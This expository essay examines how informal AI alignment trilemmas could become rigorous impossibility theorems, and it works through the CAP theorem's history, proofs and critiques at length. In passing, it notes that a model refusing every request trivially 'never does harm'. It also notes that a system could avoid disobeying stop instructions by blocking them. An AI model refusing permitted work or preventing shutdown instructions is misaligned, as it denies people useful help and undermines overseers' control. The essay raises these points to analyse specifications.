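# Turning informal alignment trade-offs into provable impossibility results

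## What an impossibility theorem says, and why alignment writers want one

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Alignment writers often state the field's difficulties as a trilemma, a claim that any two of three desirable properties can hold together but not all three. For example, Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, claims that no method that trains a system on human feedback can combine strong optimisation, faithful capture of human values and reliable generalisation to new situations. Gaikwad presents this as a theorem and likens it to the CAP theorem, a proved result about distributed databases. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, keep the same three properties but call their version an engineering checklist, and add that a method may well improve on all three at once.

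These positions need not conflict, because the one-sentence trilemma is too vague to be true or false. Anyone who wants to prove or refute it has to know which methods it covers, what can go wrong with the feedback, what degree of faithfulness it requires, and whether the failure happens always or only sometimes.

### Human feedback and proxy reward

Nobody can write down what people value as a formula, so developers have systems learn it from human judgements. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) describes in three stages. First, developers train a language model to imitate human-written demonstrations. Next, they show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model gives each output a single score, r, and the difference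 between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one output to the other. An output that scores two points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce outputs with a high r, while penalising large departures from the first-stage model.

The number r is a proxy reward, the score a system trains on, which can differ from what people value. Human raters tend to reward flattery, as Sahoo and colleagues note, and training then amplifies it. This can't be detected from a high score alone. Ulurmak and Kurban use the term "divergence" only when the proxy improves but a separate measurement of the target does not.

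How strongly training pushes towards a high proxy reward is the optimisation pressure, written β. In the model that Gaikwad analyses, training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At β = 0 nothing changes. Take two answers that are equally likely to begin with, one of which scores a point higher. At β = 1 the system gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other, and at β = 5 almost 150 times as often. If that extra point came from flattery, a small error in the proxy has become nearly the whole of the system's behaviour. (Sahoo and colleagues use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, so in their formulas a large β means weak pressure.)

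### The parts of an impossibility theorem

Suppose a closed box holds a card that is either red or blue. A device on top of the box has a lamp that can shine red or blue, and nothing inside the box can affect the device. The lamp must eventually come on, and it must never show the wrong colour. No device can meet both requirements. Because the card has no effect on the device, the lamp behaves the same way over a red card as over a blue one. If it stays dark, it fails the first requirement. If it comes on, it shows the same colour over either card, so it is wrong for one of them.

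An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system of a stated kind has all the stated properties in a stated setting. This toy version has the same parts as a serious one. The class of systems is every device with a two-colour lamp, including devices nobody has thought of yet. The setting, meaning the assumptions about what can happen to a system, is that either card may be in the box and that no signal gets out. The properties are that the lamp comes on and that it never shows the wrong colour. If one of these parts changes, the theorem may no longer hold. For example, a device with a camera could succeed if the box had a window, and a lamp that always shows red would succeed if every card were red.

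In practice, stating the parts of an impossibility theorem can be harder than finding the argument. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, gives an example from 1976. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard were studying two programs that take turns with one resource and coordinate only through a single shared variable, and they wanted to know how many values the variable needs. Earlier papers had offered algorithms for such problems, but their specifications were so loose that each paper seemed to solve a slightly different problem. Cremers and Hibbard found that three values are enough for fair sharing and proved that two are not. To do so, they had to describe the correctness conditions separately from the allowed programs and specify who controls each action. A program must be able to request the resource at any time. Otherwise, an algorithm could satisfy the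 conditions by preventing requests. A claim about AI systems that obey stop instructions needs the same care, because a system could avoid disobeying by preventing the instructions from arriving.

A proof can cover systems nobody has built. Lynch collected more than a hundred impossibility proofs about distributed computing, where several programs or machines work together, and found that they all rest on one idea: a process that receives the same information in two situations does the same thing in both. An indistinguishability argument therefore proves a task impossible by finding two situations that give the process the same information but require different behaviour. The red and blue cards are such a pair, and the argument requires no knowledge of the device's machinery.

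### For every system there is a run

A run is one complete history of a system's inputs, messages and outputs. In the toy example it consists of a card in the box and whatever the lamp then does. Impossibility theorems of the kind that matter here have the form "for every system there is a run in which some property fails", and the order of the words is part of the content. Write D for a device and c for a card:

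- For every D there is a c such that D fails on c. This is true, and it is the theorem above.
- There is a c such that every D fails on c. This is false, because a red bulb copes with the red card and a blue bulb with the blue one.

The even stronger claim that every device fails on every card is false for the same reason, yet that is what many people hear when told something is impossible.

An impossibility theorem can hold even when some systems work nearly all the time. Gilbert and Lynch describe a 1985 example in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. Several machines must agree on a value that one of them proposed, but messages may take any amount of time to arrive and one machine may crash. Every protocol that prevents disagreement has some run in which no machine crashes and the machines still never decide. Engineers build agreement protocols anyway, and most of these assume that the network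 will eventually deliver messages on time for long enough. Under that added assumption, agreement is possible as long as fewer than half the machines crash.

A good track record does not refute an impossibility theorem. Engineers usually take "availability" to mean the share of requests that a service answered over some period, which they can measure only afterwards. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) contrasts this with the theorem's definition, under which an algorithm is available only if every request to a working machine gets a response in every possible run. Gaikwad's trilemma is likewise a claim that no method can *guarantee* all three properties, so a chatbot that behaved well for a year is not a counterexample. A sound proof of the trilemma also would not show that any particular chatbot has learned the wrong values.

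### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort many of the properties in these theorems into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, at any moment of any run. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, though bad things may happen along the way. Gilbert and Lynch give consistency as an example of safety, meaning that every response a client gets from a database is correct, and availability as an example of liveness, meaning that every request eventually gets a response. For the lamp, never showing the wrong colour is a safety property and eventually coming on is a liveness property.

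If the lamp shows the wrong colour at ten o'clock, safety has failed and nothing that happens later can repair it. Watching for a finite time cannot establish that liveness has failed, because a lamp that is still dark at ten may come on at eleven. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the lamp must come on within a minute, an observer can see at the end of the minute whether it has failed to. So a writer who says that an AI system must respond "promptly" has to choose between a deadline and an eventual response, and a proof for one may not carry over to the other.

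Safety and liveness are each easy to satisfy alone. A lamp that stays dark for ever is safe, and a red bulb is live. *Safety and Liveness* (2012), a blog post about databases, makes this point about eventual consistency, the promise that all copies of the data will agree in the end. Eventual consistency is only a liveness property, so a useless system can provide it. A database whose copies all answer "zero" for ever is one such trivial solution. If the only requirement in alignment were that a language model never does harm, a model that refuses every request would be the equivalent.

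### Four claims that sound alike

"You cannot have all three" sometimes means that such a system is logically impossible, because its existence would contradict the definitions and the setting. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes this kind of claim about procedures that certify AI systems as aligned. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a definition of alignment that covers an unlimited range of inputs, no procedure can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). For each pair of properties, Agarwal also gives a procedure that has both, as a trilemma should. The complete and tractable procedure is trivial, since it always answers "aligned".

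Checking whether each pair of properties is compatible exposes a problem in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026). The paper considers questions that the facts in the prompt do not settle, such as which of two students should get a scholarship when one has better grades and the other greater need. Venugopal conjectures that a model's answer to such a question cannot be strictly correct, strictly unbiased and decisive all at once. This separates the setting, where the facts leave more than one answer open, from the properties, which many slogans don't do. The impossibility holds under the paper's definitions, but they are so strict that it is hardly a trilemma. Decisiveness conflicts with lack of bias because a decisive answer has to name a student and an unbiased one can't. It also conflicts with correctness, because a correct answer has to follow from the facts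 and neither name does. Only correctness and lack of bias are compatible, and a model achieves both by declining to choose.

A lower bound is a proof that some quantity, such as an error rate or a number of computing steps, cannot fall below a stated amount. The box yields one if the device may toss coins. Say the lamp always comes on, and shines red with probability p. It is then wrong with probability 1 − p over a red card and p over a blue card, and one of those numbers is at least one half. So every device that always answers errs at least half the time on one of the cards. Lynch counts lower bounds as impossibility results, which is sensible because they too are statements about every system in a class. But a lower bound still allows a system that accepts the error or uses the resources required. Sahoo and colleagues claim a lower bound for alignment, in which a system that closely represents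 the values of a global population, and is also robust to attacks and changed conditions, needs a number of computing steps that doubles with each added dimension of context. Fifty dimensions would multiply the number of steps by about 10^15. If the bound is right, the obstacle is the amount of computation, which depends on how many dimensions human values really need.

An observed trade-off is a pattern among systems people have tried. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations with three models in 16 languages and hypothesizes from them that aligned systems cannot stay internally coherent, conform to others' expectations and be transparent all at once. The paper explicitly describes this as an empirical regularity, not a mathematical theorem. The online essay *Pick Two AI Trilemma* argues from examples for a similar trade-off among generality, agency and alignment. Chatbots are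 general and aligned but do not act on their own, while the Go program AlphaGo pursues its task but can do little else. The essay says the trilemma may be surmountable in principle. One new system with all three properties would refute a trade-off of this kind, with no need to find a mistake in a proof.

The last category is rules of thumb, which people should judge by whether they lead to better decisions. *The CAP Theorem for AI Agents*, a forum post, tells engineers that an agent can have at most two of autonomy, reliability and creativity, and concedes that the result is "less rigorous" than its model. The post starts a proof by assuming that an agent has some chance ε of error on any task. If ε stays constant and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n tasks is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which for ε = 0.001 reaches 63% after a thousand tasks and 99% after five thousand.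 This calculation applies equally to an uncreative agent that makes errors, so it gives a trade-off between autonomy and reliability that doesn't depend on creativity. The post's advice to decide early which property to give up may still be good.

### Why the comparison is with CAP

With a proof that no perfect method exists, researchers can stop looking for one and choose among imperfect ones. Gaikwad thinks the CAP theorem did this for database designers and wants alignment research to follow. Sahoo and colleagues likewise hope to move the debate from how to fix learning from human feedback to which trade-offs people will accept, though they also worry that developers will cite such results to excuse biased systems. Both the hope and the worry depend on whether the claim is a proven impossibility or an observed trade-off. Treating an observed trade-off as a theorem could lead people to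 abandon research that would have worked.

CAP concerns services that keep data on several machines. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no such service can guarantee both consistency and availability if the network may lose messages, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. Alignment writers cite CAP by name but rely on it to different degrees. Gaikwad calls the feedback trilemma structural "like CAP", Venugopal copies the theorem's logical form, and Agarwal lists it as a precedent while arguing that certification faces two independent obstacles at once. Ulurmak and Kurban cite it only as historical inspiration and claim no mathematical equivalence.

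The CAP theorem is also a good comparison because its history is well documented, including its problems. It began as a slogan, "pick any two", which Kleppmann reports was later judged misleading. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that the proof was technically rather simple but became her third most cited publication, and that some variations on the problem stayed impossible while others turned out to have solutions. The revision continues in *Complete CALM* (2026), which examines which specifications Brewer's conjecture covers and gives an exact condition for those it does not.

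## Brewer's conjecture and the Gilbert and Lynch proof

Engineers knew about the conflict behind CAP long before it had a name. Johnson and Thomas (1975), in *The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases*, dealt with login records on the ARPANET. Several sites each kept a copy, so that people could still log in when one site was down. Johnson and Thomas considered what happens when the network splits and a program on each side tries to lock the same record before changing it. If both programs get the lock, neither has exclusive access. If both wait for the network to recover, they may wait arbitrarily long. If one site controls all the locks, the others depend on it for every change. For the login records they settled for a weaker guarantee, that all copies of an entry will match once people stop changing it and the sites have had time to exchange messages. Under this guarantee, a user could set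 a value at one site, later set a new one at another, and find that the first had survived because the sites' clocks were out of sync.

*Sacrificing Serializability to Attain High Availability of Data in an Unreliable Network* (Fischer and Michael, 1982) describes the conflict between availability and serializability in general terms. Availability requires every node (a machine in the system) with a copy of the data to keep working when the network fails. Serializability, the usual correctness condition for databases, requires the same results as if all transactions had run one after another, and it allows at most one of those nodes to keep working. Fischer and Michael gave up serializability in an electronic appointment calendar, where users see every appointment that has reached their own node and resolve clashes later.

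Eric Brewer recognized the same trade-off in the late 1990s. He taught at Berkeley and had co-founded Inktomi, a company whose system handled half of all web searches. He told Software Engineering Radio that he had the insight independently but was not the first to have it. Networking researchers have since written to him that they made the point in the 1980s. His contribution was to state it for people who build databases.

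### "Pick at most 2"

Brewer and Armando Fox published the principle in 1999 in *Harvest, Yield, and Scalable Tolerant Systems*. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog about distributed computing, quotes it: "Strong Consistency, High Availability, Partition-resilience: Pick at most 2."

Kleppmann reports what Fox and Brewer meant by the three terms. Strong consistency was one-copy serializability, which is serializability plus the requirement that all the copies together behave like a single one. Data was highly available if anyone who wanted it could always reach at least one replica (copy). Partition-resilience meant that the system as a whole could survive a partition, a network failure that loses all messages between two groups of nodes, but Fox and Brewer did not define "survive". They also offered a weaker principle, summarised in Papers I Read, that stronger guarantees about any two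 of the properties mean weaker guarantees about the third.

Brewer presented the claim in July 2000 in *Towards Robust Distributed Systems* (Brewer, 2000), a talk at PODC, an academic conference on the theory of distributed computing. One of his slides calls it "The CAP Theorem", but he had no proof, and in the printed abstract he described the ideas in the talk as "not (yet) provable principles". He gave examples of systems that keep each pair of properties. A database at a single site gives up tolerance of partitions. A distributed database that relies on majority votes gives up availability, because the smaller side of a split has to stop. The Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into network addresses, gives up consistency and sometimes returns old entries. Brewer said that real internet services mix these approaches. For example, Inktomi used strict databases for user profiles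 and for the logs that its revenue depended on, and looser methods elsewhere.

Other slides treat the properties as matters of degree. Yield is the fraction of queries that get an answer, so a service that drops one connection in ten has a yield of 90%. Harvest is the fraction of the complete result that an answer contains. Inktomi spread its data randomly over its machines, so losing one machine reduced the harvest by about 1%. Brewer proposed that harvest multiplied by yield is roughly constant for given equipment. With half the machines down for an upgrade, a service could either answer every query using half the data or answer half the queries using all the data. In *Harvest and Yield*, Brooker (2014) likes both concepts but complains that the 1999 paper doesn't define them precisely.

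So Brewer had both a slogan with three yes-or-no properties and a more accurate picture in which they vary continuously. He told Software Engineering Radio that he led with the slogan because people were not yet ready to hear that they had to choose at all. Database builders first told him that he was simply wrong. His reply was to consider a main database with a backup. If the connection between them fails, either the main database carries on and the backup falls behind, or the whole system has to stop. (Later Brewer, in *CAP Twelve Years Later*, called the "2 of 3" wording misleading.)

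### Three definitions

Neither version of the conjecture was defined precisely enough to prove. Gilbert and Lynch supplied the necessary definitions in their 2002 paper, *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Instead of a whole web service, they considered a register, an object that holds one value and accepts two operations, writing a new value and reading the current one. Using such a simple object makes the theorem stronger. Any database that can store and return a value can serve as a register, so whatever is impossible for a register is also impossible for the database.

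Gilbert and Lynch define consistency as linearizability, which Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced in 1990. Every operation must look as if it happened at one instant on a single copy of the data. In practice an operation takes time, and a client knows only when it sent the request and when the response came back. An online lecture with the same title as the paper explains the definition as a game in which the player guesses an instant between the request and the response for each operation. If some set of guesses explains every value that the reads returned, the run is linearizable. If one client writes 2 while another writes 8, and a read after both returns 2, the guess that the 8 took effect first explains the result. If the next read returned 8, no guess would work, because the 8 would have to come both before and after the 2. Gilbert and Lynch point out that a read which begins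 after a write has finished must therefore return that write's value or a later one.

One-copy serializability has no such requirement. Kleppmann notes that it does not guarantee recent values, though it does cover transactions that involve several items, which linearizability does not. Suppose a register holds 0, someone writes 9, and a minute later someone else reads 0. This run is not linearizable, but it is serializable, because the results are the same as if the read had come first. Showing that a partition defeats serializability therefore requires a different run, such as one in which two customers on opposite sides of the partition each check that the last seat is free and then book it. If the two transactions had run one after the other, whichever customer went second would have found the seat taken.

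Gilbert and Lynch call a system available if every request to a non-failing node eventually gets a response. They describe this definition as weak because it sets no deadline, but strong because it applies even during severe network failures. It is also stricter than Fox and Brewer's 1999 definition. If one of three nodes loses contact with the other two, the data is still highly available under the 1999 definition as long as every client can reach one of the two connected nodes. Gilbert and Lynch require the isolated node to respond as well, as Fischer and Michael had in 1982.

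In a footnote, Gilbert and Lynch note another departure from Brewer, who had required a response only to *almost all* requests. They require a response to all requests for simplicity, on the grounds that the result is the same when arbitrary failures can occur. That is right if "almost all" means that each request has, say, a 99% chance of a response whatever the network does. The run that proves the theorem needs only two responses, and both will come at least 98% of the time. But "almost all" could also mean a share of requests over a long period, as in Brewer's yield, and then it matters how long partitions last. A service might refuse every request during a one-minute partition each week and otherwise work perfectly. If requests arrive evenly, it answers 99.99% of them and is never inconsistent, but it is unavailable under the theorem's definition. On this reading, the footnote's claim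 holds only if partitions can last for most of the time.

Gilbert and Lynch replaced the requirement to "survive" partitions with a statement that the network may lose arbitrarily many messages sent from one node to another. Even the loss of a single message counts as a momentary partition. Brewer had remarked in his talk that isolating one node is equivalent to that node failing, so only partitions into larger groups matter. Gilbert and Lynch reply that their results hold even if each side of the partition has at least two nodes.

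Under this definition, partition tolerance is an assumption about the network rather than a property like the other two. The theorem therefore lists only availability and linearizability, and requires both to hold no matter which messages the network loses.

### Theorem 1, with two nodes

The first theorem assumes an asynchronous network, in which messages may take any length of time and nodes have no clocks. What a node does depends only on the messages it has received and its own computation. Theorem 1 states that no algorithm on such a network can implement a register that is available and linearizable in every fair run, including runs in which the network loses messages. (A run is fair if no part of the system stops getting its turn to act.)

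Suppose such an algorithm runs on two nodes, one in Oslo and one in Lima, with a register that starts at 0. Consider three runs in which the network loses every message between the two cities.

1. A client asks Oslo to write 9, and nobody asks Lima for anything. Oslo receives nothing from Lima, but availability requires a response. After some finite time, Oslo confirms the write.
2. Nobody writes. A client asks Lima to read the register. Availability again requires a response, and it has to be 0, because that is the only value the register has ever had.
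3. A client asks Oslo to write 9, and Oslo confirms the write exactly as before. Then a client asks Lima to read the register.

Whether the read follows the write or nobody wrote at all, Lima receives one request from a client and no messages from Oslo. Lima has no clock, so the time that has passed doesn't affect it, and it returns 0 in both cases. But when the write of 9 finishes before the read begins, a linearizable register must return 9, so the claimed algorithm does not exist.

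This is an indistinguishability argument with the same structure as the one about the lamp and the hidden card. The write in Oslo corresponds to the card, and Lima's response corresponds to the lamp.

The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so no design can avoid the result. Oslo could send the new value a thousand times, but the network would lose every message. Oslo could wait for Lima to acknowledge the new value before sending its confirmation, but then it would never respond when the network is down, and the register would not be available. The register would also be unavailable if Lima waited to hear from Oslo before answering. Every algorithm fails in one of the three runs, though its designers can choose which. The proof extends to more nodes by replacing Oslo and Lima with two groups, and nodes within a group can exchange any number of messages.

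A similar result was already in print when Brewer gave his talk. Decentralized Thoughts traces the essence of the theorem to a 1984 paper that Lynch wrote with Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer. The paper shows that a service replicated across several machines cannot guarantee both safety and liveness if half or more of the machines may crash. This is related to Brewer's conjecture because a crashed group of machines looks, to the rest, just like a group on the far side of a partition.

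### Failure without any lost messages

Corollary 1.1 states that no register on an asynchronous network can always respond and be linearizable, even if linearizability is required only in runs where the network delivers every message. This weaker requirement would be a natural compromise, since partitions are rare on a good network.

The proof reuses the bad run, in which Lima returns 0 at some definite moment after Oslo has confirmed the 9. A new run is identical up to and including that response, but afterward the network delivers every message that Oslo and Lima sent. The network in this run is slow but loses nothing. Lima's response is still wrong, because linearizability is a safety property and no later event can repair a violation.

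Gilbert and Lynch explain the result by noting that, without clocks, an algorithm cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one. A register that is always available must eventually respond even if it receives nothing, because the message it needs may never come. A slow network can deliver that message just after the response. So every register that always responds will return outdated values in some runs where the network is merely slow. Theorem 1 alone would not have ruled out the view that inconsistency is a problem only when messages are lost.

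### Adding clocks

Real machines have clocks, and in the second half of the paper the nodes do too. In Gilbert and Lynch's partially synchronous network, all clocks run at the same rate but may show different times. Every message either arrives within a known time, t_msg, or never arrives. A node processes each message it receives within a known time, t_local. For illustration, let t_msg be 100 milliseconds and t_local 10 milliseconds.

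Theorem 2 states that a register still cannot be both available and linearizable in every run, but the proof needs a small change. Suppose Oslo took three seconds to confirm its write. A node with a clock might behave differently after three seconds than at the start, so the proof can no longer just put the read after the write and treat Lima as being in the same state as before. Gilbert and Lynch therefore add a delay to the run without a write, so that the client in that run also waits three seconds before asking Lima to read. They then superimpose the two runs, so that the write takes place in Oslo while Lima is idle. Lima receives the same request at the same clock reading whether or not Oslo has written, and returns 0 either way.

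Corollary 1.1, however, has no counterpart in this setting. Its proof depends on delivering messages after the wrong response, however late that may be, and here a message that has not arrived after 100 milliseconds never will. One central node can therefore hold the register while the others forward requests to it. A request and its answer take at most 2 × t_msg + t_local, which is 210 milliseconds. If a node has received no answer by then, the network must have lost either the request or the answer. The node responds to its client anyway, with the best value it has for a read and with a confirmation for a write. This register always responds, and it can return an outdated value only in a run where the network has lost a message.

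For a register that always responds, the results are therefore:

| Setting | Linearizable in every run | Linearizable in every run without lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| No clocks, no limit on delays | Impossible (Theorem 1) | Impossible (Corollary 1.1) |
| Clocks, and a known limit on delays | Impossible (Theorem 2) | Possible (central node with a timer) |

The one positive entry holds only if the known limit on message delay is accurate. If an engineer sets the timer for 100-millisecond messages and the network sometimes takes 200, nodes will treat late messages as lost and return outdated values even though none were lost. Brewer told Software Engineering Radio that when a timer runs out, it often does not matter whether a partition is the cause. The system must either keep trying, possibly forever, or go ahead and give up consistency.

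### An algorithm for each pair

"Pick at most 2" also suggests that any two of the properties are compatible, and Gilbert and Lynch check this. A register that doesn't have to be available can ignore every request, so it never returns a wrong value, whatever the network does. Because this solution is trivial, they also give a better one. A central node holds the value, and the other nodes forward requests to it and wait as long as necessary for the answer. Some clients get no response during a partition, but if the network delivers every message, every client gets one. Many databases that use locks or majority votes offer this kind of guarantee.

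The same central-node algorithm provides consistency and availability on any network that never splits. Gilbert and Lynch suggest local networks within an organisation as examples. The algorithm can serve for both pairs because giving up partition tolerance means assuming a better network rather than giving up a property of the system. Brooker, who builds databases at Amazon, objects to presenting this as an option. He argues that someone who claims to have picked consistency and availability must either mean something weaker than linearizability or serializability by consistency, mean a kind of availability that lets the smaller side of a partition stop, or be "in denial" about partitions, which do happen.

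Finally, if a register need not be consistent, it can trivially stay available during a partition by always returning 0. Web caches are more useful than this, since their copies of pages are often slightly out of date but rarely worthless. Distinguishing a cache from the useless register requires a definition of consistency that is weaker than linearizability but still rules out always returning 0.

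### t-connected consistency

Gilbert and Lynch end their paper with such a definition. A register with *t-connected consistency* may return outdated values during a partition, but there is a limit, t, on how long this can go on once the network recovers. If the network loses no messages in a run, the run has to be linearizable. If it does lose messages, there has to be an ordering of the operations that satisfies four conditions:

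- It puts all the writes in order, and places every read before or after each write.
- Each read returns the value of the last write before it in the ordering, or the starting value if there is none.
- Requests that clients make at the same node keep their order.
- If one operation finishes, the network then loses nothing for longer than t, and another operation begins after that, the second operation does not come before the first in the ordering.

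The last condition is the one that weakens linearizability, which requires the same of any two operations where one finishes before the other begins, whether or not a quiet interval separates them. In the run that proves Theorem 1, Lima returns 0 after Oslo has confirmed a write of 9. The weaker t-connected consistency allows this because the ordering may place Lima's read before Oslo's write. Once the network has worked properly for longer than t, the ordering must place Oslo's write before any new read in Lima, so that read has to return 9 or a newer value.

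The algorithm adds a timer to the central-node algorithm. The central node, C, numbers the writes in the order they arrive and broadcasts the latest value and its number at regular intervals. To read, a node sends a request to C and waits up to 210 milliseconds. If no answer comes, it returns the value with the highest number it has received from C. To write, a node sends the new value to C, again waits up to 210 milliseconds, and then confirms the write to its client whether or not C has acknowledged it. If C has not, the node keeps resending the value until it does.

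The limit t must be long enough for a resent write to reach C and for a broadcast from C to reach everyone else. Suppose nodes resend once a second and C broadcasts once a second. Each step then takes at most a second of waiting plus 110 milliseconds for delivery and processing, so a t of 2.5 seconds is enough.

Gilbert and Lynch prove that this algorithm is t-connected consistent, but the proof seems to have a gap. They treat the condition about requests at the same node as obvious, because each node handles its requests in order. Suppose Lima has lost contact with C, and a client at Lima writes 7 and then reads. The write times out and Lima confirms it. The read times out too, so Lima returns the latest value it has received from C, which may still be the original 0. Since the read came after the write at the same node, the ordering must place it after the write of 7, so 0 is not a permitted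 response. In this case it would be enough for Lima to store writes that C has not acknowledged and return the latest of them. Another version of the paper, with a slightly different definition, mentions in its proof a node that returns its own earlier write, so Gilbert and Lynch may have had this in mind. The gap does not affect the impossibility theorems.

Johnson and Thomas guaranteed in 1975 only that copies would eventually agree once people stopped making changes. Gilbert and Lynch's definition applies while changes continue, and it sets a time limit, so an observer can show that a system has violated it. It needs clocks and a known limit on delays because it requires linearizability whenever no messages are lost, which Corollary 1.1 rules out for an always-available register on an asynchronous network.

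The definition is also rather weak for large systems. The time limit starts only when the network loses no messages anywhere, which may seldom be true for even a few seconds among thousands of machines. Gilbert and Lynch say one could generalise the definition to cases where only some nodes are in contact, but leave this to future work. They also leave open how to formalise what they think most real systems provide, "most of the data, most of the time", which is close to what Brewer had called harvest and yield.

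## What the proof's definitions left out

People often cite the CAP theorem to explain why an eventually consistent database, which lets its copies differ for a while, can stay available during a partition while a linearizable one can't. In his 2015 critique, Kleppmann argues that Theorem 1 does not support this explanation. The theorem says that no register can be both available and linearizable in every run if the network may lose messages. His objections mostly concern the definitions, and some are much stronger than others.

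### Availability in the proof and in operation

The theorem's yes-or-no availability can differ in either direction from the percentage that engineers measure. Suppose a database sends all writes through one leading node, and a fault cuts a single client off from that node but not from the other nodes. The client can't write, so the database is unavailable in the theorem's sense, even if nobody else notices the fault. If every node responds to every request it receives, the database is available by the theorem's definition, even while a broken connection stops its clients from reaching any node.

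Brooker (2024) gives an example with seven clients. A partition leaves six of them on the side with most of the nodes, where they can read and write as usual. The seventh can read only old values and can't write, so the database is unavailable by the theorem's definition.

Brooker (2018), in *Availability and availability*, explains that how much the difference matters depends on where the clients are. A client of a consistent system loses service when it can't reach a majority of the nodes, while a client of an available system loses it only when it can't reach any. If all the nodes are in one building and the clients are spread around the world, a client that can't reach a majority usually can't reach any. The difference is larger if the nodes are spread out in the same way as the clients. Brooker adds that clients on the majority side can be affected too, because the system takes time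 to detect a failure and work around it, and because one request may depend on several databases that each need a majority.

None of this affects the proof, but it does mean that the theorem can't tell anyone how much uptime to expect.

### A response after a week

Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no deadline, so a register that takes a week to answer every request counts as available, and a client that has waited six days can't show that it isn't. In a passage Kleppmann quotes, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport explains that theorists accept such definitions because, although people want a program to finish within, say, 100 years, proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing. They prove instead that it eventually finishes.

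Theorem 1 has a serious problem because it gives a register unlimited time, which lets the register wait for the network to recover. A lenient requirement like this normally makes an impossibility theorem stronger, since if no register can meet the requirement with unlimited time, none can meet it in half a second.

### Nodes that declare themselves failed

The definition requires a response only from non-failing nodes, and it doesn't say how many nodes may fail. Kleppmann points out that if an algorithm can crash its own nodes, it can be available by crashing all of them, since no node then has to respond. That solution is trivial, but a more sensible algorithm can crash only some of its nodes. If a permanent partition separates two nodes from the other three, the two can crash themselves when they detect that they can't reach a majority, while the three continue as a linearizable register.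 Every node that has not failed then responds correctly despite the partition.

The original paper's setting seems to block this trick, because Gilbert and Lynch state in their introduction that they don't consider failures in which nodes stop. If nodes can't fail, one that switches itself off counts as not responding, so the register is not available. The trick becomes possible when people quote the definition of availability without this assumption. Kleppmann's own version also blocks it by assuming that nodes never crash. It would also be enough to say that the environment, and never the algorithm, decides which nodes fail.

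### Partition tolerance as an assumption

Kleppmann thinks it is misleading to say that an algorithm "provides" partition tolerance, because it is an assumption about the network. In his blog post *Please stop calling databases CP or AP* (Kleppmann, 2015), he calls the term "terribly mis-named".

The confusion affects the labels CP, AP and CA, which engineers give to databases according to the two properties each supposedly keeps. The University of Washington lecture notes *The CAP theorem* ask how a CA system differs from a CP one, since both give up availability during a partition. According to Kleppmann, some writers answer that a CP system keeps the majority side running, while a CA system may fail catastrophically because its designers assumed that partitions would not happen. That makes it odd to call the CA system available and the CP system unavailable. An algorithm that assumes no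 partitions guarantees nothing if one occurs. It may delete data, or stop responding even after the network recovers, and Kleppmann cites tests of real systems that behaved this way.

To drop the assumption of partitions, it is enough to guarantee that the pattern of failures that breaks the algorithm never occurs, as The Paper Trail's *The Theorem That Will Not Go Away* (2010) observes. The network can still fail in other ways. For example, a protocol for five nodes that works whenever three of them can communicate doesn't need protection against the isolation of one. So "partitions may occur" is too vague an assumption for a proof, which needs to specify which messages the network may lose and for how long.

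### Waiting for the network to recover

Gilbert and Lynch say that the network may lose "arbitrarily many messages", which could mean any finite number or include losing every message forever. Kleppmann's central objection is that Theorem 1 fails on the first reading and proves too much on the second.

Kleppmann thinks most real networks have *fair-loss links*, on which each message has some chance of arriving. A link may lose everything for seconds or hours, but the fault eventually ends, perhaps after someone repairs a cable. A node that keeps resending a message will eventually get it through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 459 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds.

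On such a network, the central-node algorithm is both linearizable and available in the theorem's sense, as long as nodes resend their requests until they get an answer. If the central node is in Oslo and a partition lasts three days, a client in Lima may wait three days for the correct value, but the algorithm still counts as available because every request eventually gets a response. Kleppmann's own example is a 1995 algorithm that relies on a majority of the nodes instead of a central one. A few months before his critique, *Paper summary* (2015), a blog post about the theorem, asked what consistency a system could provide if messages eventually arrive. Such a system can provide linearizability if clients are willing to wait.

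The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because it has Oslo confirm a write while the network is losing every message. Oslo has to do this only because availability requires a response even if the network never recovers. If every partition ends, Oslo can wait. Kleppmann calls this step an error in the proof's reasoning. He says the algorithm determines when a write finishes, so the proof can't assume that the write finishes before the read begins. If an algorithm confirms the write only after the read has begun, the two operations overlap and the old value is a correct answer.

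This seems too harsh if partitions can last forever. A client can delay its read until the write has finished, and availability guarantees that the write will finish. Gilbert and Lynch probably had permanent partitions in mind, since they require a correct response from a node even if every other node fails. But the theorem depends on this assumption, so they should have stated it.

But if partitions can last forever, eventual consistency is impossible too, because nothing a client writes in Oslo ever reaches Lima and the copies never agree. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't show that eventually consistent databases have an advantage, because both kinds of database are possible if every partition ends and neither is possible if some never do.

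Eventual consistency can be said to hold during a permanent partition, where linearizability fails, but only because its usual informal definition exempts such partitions. The definition says that the copies will agree if clients stop writing *and enough communication takes place*. During a permanent partition there isn't enough communication, so the copies can disagree without violating the definition. A fair comparison has to give linearizability the same exemption.

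### The repaired statement

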